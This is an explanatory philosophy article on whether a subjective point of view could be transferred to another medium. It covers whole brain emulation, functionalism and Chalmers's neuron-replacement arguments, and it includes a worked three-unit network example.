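# Can a subjective point of view leave the body? Functionalism, embodiment and the transfer of consciousness to other media

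## What it would mean to detach a point of view from a body

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical procedure in which engineers would copy the organisation of a person's brain into a computer or another artificial system and run it there. No one has done this to a human being. Some philosophers and technologists think that, if it worked, the person would wake up in the new system and carry on living. Their confidence rests more on a view about what a conscious subject is than on engineering. They hold that being a subject depends only on how a network is organised, whatever it is made of, and that a subject could therefore be taken out of a living body and continued in another medium, or substrate (the physical material in which a process runs, such as living tissue or silicon). This view is based on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal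 role and not by its material.

### What a point of view is

Most of the literature uses a definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. His 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" proposed that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism. Bats find their way by echolocation. A zoologist could learn everything about a bat's ears and nerves and still not know what the echoes are like for the bat, though presumably they are like something. Most people think there is nothing it is like to be a stone. A system has a subjective point of view, or subjectivity, when there is something it is like to be that system, for that system. Someone floating in the dark with no idea where she is still has a subjective point of view, even though the phrase suggests a spot from which one looks out.

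Having a point of view is also different from being intelligent. One can at least imagine a system that solves hard problems without having a point of view, and a bat can feel pain without much intelligence. Personality is a set of dispositions, such as shyness or a short temper, and an actor can reproduce many of another person's dispositions without acquiring her experiences. Memory and experience can also exist separately, since a diary stores the past without feeling anything and a patient who can no longer form lasting memories still feels a toothache.

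A person, in the sense that goes back to John Locke, has a point of view and is also aware of herself and of her own continuation over time. *Can we upload our minds?* (2013), an essay on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* about an article by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, takes the Lockean person to be what uploading has to preserve. That is probably what people who hope to upload themselves care about. But having a point of view is more basic than being a person in Locke's sense, because a newborn baby very likely has a point of view without being such a person, and nothing could be such a person without a point of view.

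Nagel's definition is neutral about functionalism, since one can accept that there is something it is like to be a person and still think that functional organisation is enough to make it so. Nagel himself argued in the same paper that no account in terms of functional states captures the subjective character of experience, because such an account might be true of robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. A functionalist will reply that the possibility of such robots is what is in dispute.

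### Scan, model, run

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) describe the imagined procedure in detail. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results.

They also define simulation and emulation formally. The original system has state x(t) at time t and receives input I. Rule f gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and rule g gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states.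 A machine that looked up all of a woman's answers in an enormous table might simulate her without emulating her.

The strict version is hard to apply to brains because as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise the brain already tolerates. An emulation that meets it does something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original would have done.

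The procedure starts with a scan that would kill the patient. Technicians would fix the brain chemically, cut it up and image the pieces, most likely with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and experts at the institute's workshop broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a harmless scan would be much harder, partly because a living brain moves with every heartbeat. Magnetic resonance imaging, the only non-invasive method they did not rule out in principle, cannot get below about 7.7 micrometres in living tissue because the water in it diffuses, which leaves the images more than a thousand times too coarse.

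Software would then build a model from the images by tracing the cells, finding the synapses where they meet, sorting the cells into types and estimating how each connection behaves. The result would be a database of parts and rules for how each part changes in response to the others. Nobody would need to know what a given piece of cortex is for. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that researchers could get all of this right and still not understand how the parts produce consciousness.

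Next, a computer runs the model. The model's rules must cover how synapses change, because an emulation with fixed synapses would probably be a badly confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories.

Finally, the emulation gets a body, either a virtual one in a virtual world or a robot. An interface turns the model's motor signals into movements and sends sensory signals back. The emulation would need a body for any extended run, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. Some bodily skill also resides in the spinal cord, so an emulation of the brain alone, attached to a standard cord, might need months of subjective time to learn to move again. On the roadmap's account, then, the point of view would exchange one body for another. Sandberg and Bostrom assume, however, that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the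 brain and some parts of the body. Defenders of embodied views, on which the living or acting body helps constitute consciousness, will reply that whether the emulation would be conscious is a harder question than whether it would behave accurately.

Surgeons could also replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts that do the same work, with no precise moment when the biological brain stops and the artificial one begins. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to be technically harder than scanning and doubt that it would come first.

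### From the telegraph to the roadmap

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal speculated that synthetic parts could replace brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness. The idea that a person is a pattern that could be sent like a message owes more to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener started from the fact that the body constantly replaces its matter, as food becomes flesh and flesh becomes waste. What lasts is a pattern, which the organism maintains by regulating its temperature, blood chemistry and so on. "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves," he wrote. Messages are also patterns, and people can transmit them, so he concluded that there is no absolute difference between transmitting a telegram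 and transmitting a human being.

He thought the obstacles were technical. The hereditary information in a single germ cell alone would fill at least an *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a probe passing through every part of the body would tend to destroy the tissue.

The argument from replacement shows that no particular atoms matter to a person's survival, but not that the kind of atoms is irrelevant. Wiener compared people to whirlpools in a river, and a whirlpool outlasts any given bucketful of water only because more water keeps arriving. His own proposal needed little more than the irrelevance of particular atoms, since his traveller was to be transmitted whole, body and brain, and rebuilt in what he called "appropriate matter", which might well have been flesh.

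Later writers proposed transferring the mind to a computer. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a surgeon might replace a conscious brain, neuron by neuron, with software. Sandberg and Bostrom credit him with the first popular account in technical terms. Moravec also argued that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it. A year later, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on how to map every connection in a human brain, and predicted that this was only a few decades away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought uploading to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he too identified himself with a pattern. Sandberg and Bostrom cite him on nanomachines that would monitor neurons from inside a living brain.

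Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* grew out of a workshop held in Oxford in May 2007. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, describes the report as a compilation of the participants' contributions and has announced plans for a revised edition. The workshop deliberately left out theory of mind and personal identity. The report's criteria of success include a "mind emulation", which has experiences of the same kind as the original, and a "personal identity emulation", which continues the original person, but it sets both aside. Most of what it discusses could succeed without settling whether an emulation would have such experiences or be the same person.

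### Three claims

The idea that a point of view could leave a body covers three ideas about functional organisation. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, their possible states, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on inputs.

1. The sufficiency claim: the right network organisation is enough for there to be a subject.
2. The medium claim: this organisation can be realised outside living tissue, for example in a computer.
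3. The transfer claim: realising it elsewhere would continue the same subject, and not create another one.

*Can we upload our minds?* reconstructs the usual argument for uploading in a form that uses all three. On this version, any medium can carry a given set of functional relationships, and a mind is simply such a set, so one can recreate a mind in a non-biological medium and thereby preserve the person. The first premise is stronger than it has to be. No one could build a working brain out of steam, but the argument only requires that some medium other than living tissue can carry the relationships.

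A neuroscientist could accept the sufficiency claim, that organisation is all there is to being a subject, and still conclude that only a brain can have the organisation in question. She might conclude this if she discovered that what a neuron does next depends on individual molecules inside it, in such a way that no coarser description of the neuron predicts it. Whole brain emulation needs what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which one can ignore the fine structure. Computers have scale separation, since one can follow the logic without following the electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

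Someone might then tell her to simulate the molecules. By the roadmap's rough estimates, this would take about 10^43 operations per second, compared with 10^18 for a network of simplified spiking neurons. How badly the medium claim fails depends on what "can" means in it. If the only obstacle is the size of the computer, the claim can still be true in principle. If the relevant activity is not computable at all, no digital computer could reproduce it, however large. Some philosophers also doubt that a computer running a description of an organisation thereby has that organisation. If they are right, the claim is false for ordinary computers even if the calculation is easy.

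One can also hold the second claim without the first, granting that a computer could have exactly the organisation of a brain but denying that there would be anything it is like to be that computer. Hauskeller thinks that philosophy alone cannot settle whether the mind can be separated from the brain, and that we would have to build an accurate emulation and see what happens. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expect that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. This seems too hopeful. A faithful emulation of a person who says she is conscious will also say that it is conscious, whether or not the sufficiency claim is true, because the engineers copied the organisation that produces those words.

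The transfer claim raises a different sort of problem, which is easy to miss because "the same" has more than one meaning. If two friends each own a paperback of *Middlemarch*, they own the same novel but different copies, so one can leave hers on a train while the other's stays on the shelf. Philosophers call the novel a type and the two paperbacks tokens of it. When new, the paperbacks are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two things rather than one. A thing can also remain numerically identical while its qualities change. A paperback with a cracked spine and coffee on page 40 is the same copy that its owner bought clean years ago. Similarly, a woman of fifty is the same person as a certain five-year-old girl, whom she hardly resembles.

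Suppose a man has a brain scan that, against the odds, does him no harm, and a computer starts running the resulting model. If we grant the first two claims, there is something it is like to be the upload. It remembers lying down for the scan and believes it is him. Meanwhile, the man goes home with a headache that the upload does not feel. It is hard to believe that he has moved into the computer. *Can we upload our minds?* makes this point with two prints of one picture, which are two things however well they match. It locates the gap in the argument at the last step, from recreating a mind to preserving a person.

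Someone who thinks, with Moravec, that a person is a pattern can answer that a subject is more like the novel than the paperback. Wiener had already accepted part of what follows from this, since he saw no inconsistency in one individual splitting into two who share a past and then grow apart. Nagel also meant a type when he spoke of a point of view, something that sufficiently similar creatures can share. But the man on the table was hoping for more than to share a type of experience with the upload. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for a personal identity emulation is closer to what he wanted, because it requires an emulation he could rationally care about in the way he cares about his own future. The sufficiency and medium claims imply only that the upload would be like him, and even exact likeness does not guarantee that he could rationally care about it in that way.

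## Functionalism: mental states defined by what they do

Much of the appeal of the sufficiency claim comes from functionalism. According to functionalists, a state is a pain because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, including its effects on other mental states. In *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) compares mental states with carburettors. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whether it is made of brass or plastic. Philosophers gave the theory its modern form in the 1960s, largely because they were dissatisfied with behaviourism and the identity theory.

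### Against behaviourism and the identity theory

Logical behaviourists held that to say someone has a mental state is to say that they are disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, for a man to have toothache is for him to be disposed to groan and rub his jaw. But what people do usually depends on several mental states at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but goes out without an umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A list of things Gene is disposed to do can't capture his belief unless it also mentions what he wants, which is another mental state.

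Identity theorists such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state, as chemists identify water with H2O. In the stock example, pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre.

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against both views. Against the behaviourists, he imagined two animals whose motor nerves are all cut, so that neither can act. One also has its pain fibres cut, so only the other can feel pain, yet their actual and potential behaviour is the same. A behaviourist might reply that the animal in pain would howl if someone repaired its nerves, but this reply relies on what is going on inside the animal and so concedes most of what a functionalist claims.

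Putnam argued that identity theorists must find a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain. It must also be a state that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. They need such a state for every other kind of mental state too. If hunger has one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses, the theory is false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some mental state is like this. He did not take seriously the reply that "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" could count as a single physical state.

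He conceded that evolution might have produced the same physical state for pain in different animals, just as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals along separate lines. But he thought this unlikely, because we identify hungry or thirsty animals by their behaviour, and similar behaviour is some reason to expect similar organisation but a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry. That seems right, but an octopus also thinks with living neurons. The example supports multiple realisability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. It doesn't show that a computer could be one of those systems, which people who hope to upload themselves need to be true.

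Putnam hypothesized that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a table of rules. For each state and combination of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the motor outputs. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, or even whether they are wholly physical. An organism that can feel pain must have the right kind of table, which Putnam could only sketch. The organism would need something like a set of preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain, roughly, when it receives inputs from these sensors that it strongly prefers to avoid.

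One drawback of this model is that each state in the table is a state of the whole organism at a given moment. Someone can be hungry, bored and in pain at once, and a single entry for the combination does not separate the pain from the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists have since adopted a method that David Lewis published in 1972.

### Pain as a place in a theory

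To introduce the method, Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagined a detective who tells a gathered group that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once the victim's business partner, Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but everyone comes to understand them, because X is whoever did everything that the detective attributes to X. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story and no other three people do, then X is Plum. This follows from the story and the facts about Plum, so the guests don't have to adopt it as a convenient hypothesis. Lewis thought that words like "pain" work in the same way, with common-sense psychology as the story and brain states as the suspects.

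The detective could have told the story without the names, by saying that there are three people such that the first was the victim's partner, the second set the bomb, and so on. This version is called the Ramsey sentence of the story, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Block applies the method to a deliberately silly theory of pain, which has three parts:

- Sitting on a tack causes pain.
- Pain causes anxiety.
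- Pain causes people to say "ouch".

To form the Ramsey sentence, we join the three parts with "and", put a variable in place of each mental term, and assert that there are states that fit. With P for "pain", Q for "anxiety" and ∃ for "there is", this gives:

∃P ∃Q (sitting on a tack causes P, and P causes Q, and P causes saying "ouch")

Being in pain is having the state that fills the first place:

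x is in pain = ∃P ∃Q (sitting on a tack causes P, and P causes Q, and P causes saying "ouch", and x is in P)

To define anxiety, we only have to change the last clause to "x is in Q". Neither definition contains a mental word, so neither is circular, even though each state is defined partly by its relation to the other. This also solves the behaviourists' difficulty with Gene, because we can jointly define his belief about the rain and his love of singing in it.

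In general, suppose a theory T has n mental terms, t₁ to tₙ. We replace them with variables to get T(x₁, …, xₙ), and define the terms as names for the states in the one sequence that makes this formula true. Lewis allowed for small mistakes in the theory, so a sequence that nearly fits will do. The terms name nothing if no sequence comes close or if two fit equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

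A definition of this kind is only as good as the theory it is based on. A doll could have a switch in its seat that closes when someone sits it on a tack, plays a recording of "ouch" and warms the battery. The closed switch fits P and the warm battery fits Q, so the doll is in pain according to the silly theory. Lewis's remedy was to include all, or at least most, of the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Psychofunctionalists would instead use the best theory that scientific psychology can produce. Critics worry that a common-sense theory would still attribute mental states to things that lack them, and that a detailed scientific theory of human minds would exclude creatures whose minds work a little differently. A faithful emulation of a human brain should satisfy either theory, so its defenders don't need to take a side.

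### One network in three media

Uploading requires a way to compare whole networks, and functional organisation provides one. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organisation solely by its parts, their states and the dependency rules, including rules for how the system's outputs depend on the previous states of its parts.

Consider a network of three units, A, B and C, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). They are threshold units, which come on when enough of the units connected to them are on. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts used idealised neurons of this sort in 1943, and as Piccinini (2004) recounts, they hoped to explain particular mental phenomena by the computations that such circuits perform. In our network, A has a threshold of one, so it comes on if at least one of B and C was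 on at the previous step. C also has a threshold of one and depends in the same way on A and B. B has a threshold of two, so it comes on only if A and C were both on. The network has no inputs, and its one output is a lamp, which is lit if C was on at the previous step. The complete table has eight rows:

| Now (A B C) | Next (A B C) | Lamp next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | off |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | lit |
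| 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 | off |
| 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 | lit |
| 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | off |
| 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 | lit |
| 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | off |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | lit |

If all three units are off, they stay off. If only A or only C is on, the activity passes back and forth between A and C forever and the lamp flashes. From any other starting point, all three units are on within two steps and stay on.

We could build this network from neurons. A unit is on if its neuron fires within a given hundredth of a second, and each neuron has synapses from the other two. One incoming spike is enough to fire A or C, while B needs two.

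We could also build it from relays, which are switches operated by the current in a coil. Current reaches A's coil if B's or C's switch is closed, and C's coil if A's or B's is closed. It reaches B's coil only if A's and C's switches, which are wired in series, are both closed. A clock makes all three relays change together.

Finally, Anna, Ben and Clara could sit round a table passing notes. Whenever a bell rings, each of them hands the other two a note that reads "yes" or "no". Anna and Clara each write "yes" on their next notes if they have just received at least one "yes", but Ben needs two. Clara also switches the lamp on or off according to her last note.

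Each of the three systems has three parts with two states apiece, and all eight rows of the table are true of it, including rows that a particular run never reaches. While the activity bounces between Anna and Clara, Ben writes "no" every time, but he would have written "yes" if he had received two.

The table leaves out everything else about them. The neurons need oxygen and the relays need a battery. The neurons take a hundredth of a second over each step and the people perhaps half a minute, but the table gives only the order of the steps, so a slow system can have the same organisation as a fast one. The table also omits that Anna understands the word "yes" and may be getting bored. Only the lamp distinguishes A from C in the table, because their rules match and we could swap their labels without changing the first two columns. Similarly, Block points out that functional definitions of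 the mind connect to the rest of the world only at the inputs and outputs.

A functionalist need not think that any of these systems has a point of view, since they are far too simple. But if a much larger network of neurons has one solely because of its organisation, then a network of relays with the same organisation, in the corresponding state, has one too. Chalmers requires the states to correspond because his sleeping twin might share his organisation but would not share his experiences.

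Block imagines an army that carries out the functional organisation of a human mind and controls a robot body, and asks whether the army as a whole could be in pain. Many people find the idea that it could absurd. Putnam's hypothesis would probably rule it out, because he added a condition that no organism capable of feeling pain has parts that could each feel pain by the same standard. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing in pain. The condition looks arbitrary, though, because it is hard to see why a system's pain should depend on whether its parts have pains of their own. If we replaced each soldier with a machine that followed the same instructions, the army's organisation would stay the same, but Putnam's condition would no longer exclude it.

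### The role and its occupant

A's being on might be the property of being in whatever state plays a certain part in the table, which the neuron, the relay and Anna can all share. Or it might be the particular state that plays this part in a given system, which is firing in the neuron and having a closed switch in the relay. Functionalists disagree about pain in the same way. Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state that plays the pain role. Realiser functionalists identify it with the state that plays the role, such as C-fibre stimulation in humans.

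Lewis's *Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) gives an early version of the second view. Lewis argued that our words for experiences pick out neural states by their causal roles, and that a neural state has its role only because of the laws of nature. Block explains the idea with the phrase "the winning number", which picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. In the same way, "pain" might pick out a brain state in us and a circuit state in a robot. Putnam thought functionalism refuted the identity theory, but Lewis used it to support a version of that theory.

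The main argument for realiser functionalism is that it lets pain cause behaviour. If I stub my toe and wince, a physiologist can in principle explain the wince fully by what happened in my nerves. The higher-level property of being in some state that plays the pain role then seems to contribute nothing to causing the wince. The main argument for role functionalism is that it lets a human being and an octopus share literally the same kind of state, which was the reason for abandoning the identity theory. Lewis could reply that they share the attribute of having pain, even if pain is a different state in each.

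The choice between role and realiser functionalism matters for uploading. On either view, we could say that an upload has pain if something in it plays the right role. But a realiser functionalist might also think that what pain is like for us depends on the neural state that plays the role. A circuit playing the same role might then feel different, or feel like nothing at all. A role functionalist who identifies the feeling itself with the role cannot accept either possibility. But she has to persuade people that the role captures what pain is like, and many philosophers doubt that any functional definition does.

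### How fine the organisation has to be

A system has functional organisation at many levels, depending on how finely we divide it. The coarsest is behaviour, the only level that a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense has to match. Suppose a machine read punched paper rolls, one for each starting state of the three-unit network. It could light the lamp at the right moments for as long as the roll lasted, but nothing in it would correspond to B's dependence on A and C. A functionalist who thinks that only behaviour matters has to treat the machine and the network alike.

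The level of the algorithm concerns the steps a system goes through to get from inputs to outputs. Two calculators can give the same answers even though one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks them up in a table. The next level down is the organisation of the neurons, where the components are individual cells and the rules describe when each one fires. The level below that is the organisation of the molecules inside the cells. Two systems that match at a finer level also match at the coarser ones, but the reverse does not hold. The three-unit network of neurons has a rich molecular organisation that the relays and the people lack.

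Chalmers works with any level of detail fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and thinks the neural level is probably fine enough for the brain. He defends this with thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time. Block mentions that the philosopher William Lycan suggested a finer level, including much of human physiology in the theory that defines mental states, to avoid ascribing minds to armies. This would exclude the army, but a computer would also have to reproduce all the physiology included in the definition.

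In September 2026, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues proposed a more systematic scheme in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. It extends the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in the study of vision, which are roughly what a system computes, by what steps, and in what physical parts. The five levels of functional description are the behavioural, the computational, the intrinsic causal-structural (how the system's physical parts act on one another), the organismic (how a whole organism is organised) and the organism-environment level, which also includes how the organism interacts with its surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues place each theory of consciousness at the level that is critical for consciousness under that theory. They treat views that require a special material as restrictions on what may realise the organisation at a given level, rather than giving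 them a separate level.

Even in human beings, the levels do not always match. Chandaria and colleagues cite patients with complete locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but show no behavioural sign of it, much like Putnam's animal with its motor nerves cut. They also find that some of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness can be read as claims about computation or as claims about physical causal structure, and that the choice of reading greatly affects the verdict on a machine. When they applied their scheme to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and does not measure how likely such models are to be conscious.

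### From functionalism to another medium

Functionalism does not imply that every medium can support mental states. A carburettor is defined by its function, which is to mix petrol with air to fuel an engine, and a computer that simulates a carburettor does not do this. A functionalist might similarly think that part of pain's role is to change the chemistry of a living body.

In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Gualtiero Piccinini holds that one can be a functionalist and still accept a non-computational theory of the mind. On his account, computation is the manipulation of medium-independent vehicles according to rules. A vehicle is medium-independent if all that matters about it is which of several values it has, as with the 0s and 1s of our network. Computational functionalism is a stronger view than functionalism because it also claims that the roles that matter for the mind are computations,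 and that running the right ones is enough for consciousness.

In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes two ways to be a functionalist without being a computational functionalist. The first is to hold that the actual inputs and outputs matter. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots can throw water balloons and cook turkeys, but a program that performed the same computations without a body could do neither. The second is to hold that some non-computational causal relations inside the system matter.

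The argument from functionalism to uploading therefore needs more premises. The first is that functionalism is true of consciousness as well as of beliefs and desires, or at least that consciousness accompanies the right organisation by a law of nature. Chalmers defends the second option. He grants that a system with a person's exact organisation but no experience may be logically possible, but argues that in the actual world experience accompanies organisation. So one can accept that the right organisation is sufficient for consciousness without thinking that consciousness is itself a functional state.

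If the sufficiency claim is true, consciousness is substrate independent, meaning that it can occur in any medium that can have the right organisation. The claim does not specify which media these are. Someone who thinks the relevant organisation extends to the molecules in each neuron can accept the claim and still conclude that only living cells qualify.

The medium claim therefore needs a second premise, that the organisation that matters is coarse enough for some non-living material to have it. Uploading to a computer also requires that computation can fill the roles, and that running the right program gives a computer that organisation. None of these premises is obviously false, but none follows from the idea that mental states are defined by what they do.

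Rejecting computational functionalism does not refute the medium claim either. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 prominent challenges to digital consciousness by how much they would show if they succeeded. The strongest would show that digital consciousness is strictly impossible, and others would suggest that it is unlikely in practice. The weakest would undermine computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible. For example, someone might think that consciousness depends on certain physical features rather than on computation, and that some digital machines have those features.

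Many people who work on these questions think a computer could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. Only 12% of respondents put the probability of anyone ever creating one below 50%. Respondents judged brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system.

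These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The sample consisted of 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise, so it is not a poll of philosophers. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible or important. The figures also don't show how many respondents are functionalists, since someone who shares Chalmers's view that a law of nature links experience to organisation could give the same 90%. Even if digital minds were certain to be possible, the transfer claim could still be false.

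## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

In the best-known argument for the sufficiency claim, surgeons replace a conscious person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person talks and behaves as she would have otherwise. If she has no experience after the last neuron is replaced, there must be some explanation of how she lost it. Chalmers argues that every such explanation is hard to believe.

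Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance. If a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache, qualia. Someone who rejects the principle might think that a silicon duplicate of a person would have no qualia, or that it would have different ones and see blue where the person sees red. He has a thought experiment against each view.

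### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching bright red and yellow uniforms while fans shout around him. Robot, his silicon duplicate, is at the same game and says the same things, but Chalmers asks us to suppose that there is nothing it is like to be Robot. Between the two is a long series of systems in which chips replace more and more neurons. In the first, a single chip replaces one neuron, and transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the chip's output back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the transducers between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemical signalling remains only at its edges and finally disappears. A system called Joe is about halfway along the series.

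We can set out the argument like this:

1. Some silicon system with the functional organisation of a conscious person has no experience. (Chalmers supposes this in order to refute it.)
2. If so, a series of systems leads from the person to the silicon system, in which each differs very slightly from the next and all have the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
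4. It does not stop suddenly.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. No conscious, rational system in working order is so badly wrong about its own experience.

Premises 2 to 6 imply that the supposition is false. Premise 5 follows from the set-up. Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the bright red uniforms, but by hypothesis he sees only a tepid pink. He may complain about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble. Chalmers defends premise 4 by pointing out that if experience stopped suddenly, we could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by swapping one neuron for its chip and back. No known law of nature contains a jump like that, and any particular place for the jump would be arbitrary.

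The argument depends mostly on premise 6. Experience also fades when someone falls asleep, but her powers of discrimination and judgement fade with it. Joe, by contrast, can still tell apart slightly different wavelengths of light as well as anyone. Robot is also wrong when it claims to see red, but Robot arguably has no conscious subject who could be mistaken. Joe is conscious, and Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a conscious, rational being could be so wrong about its own experience.

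### Dancing qualia

This argument cannot rule out inverted qualia. If Chalmers sees red and his duplicate sees blue, the systems in between might see various purples, and every distinction they claim to see could be one that they really do see. Chalmers therefore adds a switch:

1. Some silicon system with the functional organisation of a person who sees red sees blue instead. (Again, this is the supposition to refute.)
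2. If so, somewhere in the series between them there are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
3. If surgeons gave the first of these systems the other's silicon circuit as a backup, a switch between the old circuit and the new one would change its experience by that much.
4. The switch would not change its functional organisation, so it would not notice anything.
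5. A rational subject who is paying attention can notice when her experience changes that much.

Premise 2 is true because, in a series of systems that are 10 percent silicon, 20 percent silicon and so on, at least one of the ten steps from red to blue must be large enough to notice. The argument depends mostly on premise 5. If it is false, someone could flip the switch back and forth, and the subject's experience of the apple on her desk would alternate between red and blue without surprising her.

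Chalmers admits that the argument leaves gaps. It can't exclude a very slight inversion, such as one between two neighbouring shades of dark red, or an inversion at the unattended edge of the visual field. It also doesn't apply directly to a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than the original, because the duplicate's circuits would not work in the original's head. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the laws of nature to permit inversions only in these cases. He also warns that if qualia could shift unnoticed when silicon replaces neurons, they might be shifting all the time, because the molecules in our neurons are constantly changing while the neurons' roles stay the same.

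Chalmers imagines having the switch installed in himself. He would report a constant shade of red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But people who believe in dancing qualia expect him to report the same thing, so the report would not count as evidence.

### A law of nature, not an identity

Chalmers gives two reasons why the arguments can establish only a law of nature linking experience to organisation, and not an identity between them. First, fading and dancing qualia are intelligible even if they never happen. Second, even if they were logically impossible, the arguments would still begin from the fact that some system with a certain organisation, such as Chalmers himself, is conscious. We know this from experience and can't derive it from a description of the organisation. He calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. It is compatible with some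 forms of property dualism, on which experience is a feature of the world in addition to its physical features.

The principle applies to silicon only if silicon can do what a neuron does, because otherwise no silicon system would have a person's organisation. It also concerns what experiences are like, not whose experiences they are.

### A trapped patient and a faulty one

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome for a patient in Joe's position. As silicon replaces more of her brain, she realises that she is going blind. She wants to cry out, but when the doctors hold up a red object, she hears her own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Her experience gradually disappears while her body keeps talking. If this could happen, premise 6 of the fading argument would be harmless, because the patient knows the truth about her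 experience but can't act on it.

Chalmers replies that there is no room in the patient for this knowledge. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if she had not had the surgery and were thinking about the basketball game. Searle surely doesn't believe that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. So the horrified thoughts would not correspond to any difference in processing anywhere in her head.

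This is a good reply, and non-functionalists can accept it too. A defender of Searle might say that a neuron's contribution to thought depends on what the rest of the brain is made of, so the same firing could support a different thought in a half-silicon brain. But the defender would then have to explain why the new thought, that the patient is going blind, happens to be accurate. Searle also considered the possibility that silicon implants would gradually paralyse the patient. In that case the chips have failed to preserve her organisation, so the principle doesn't apply to her.

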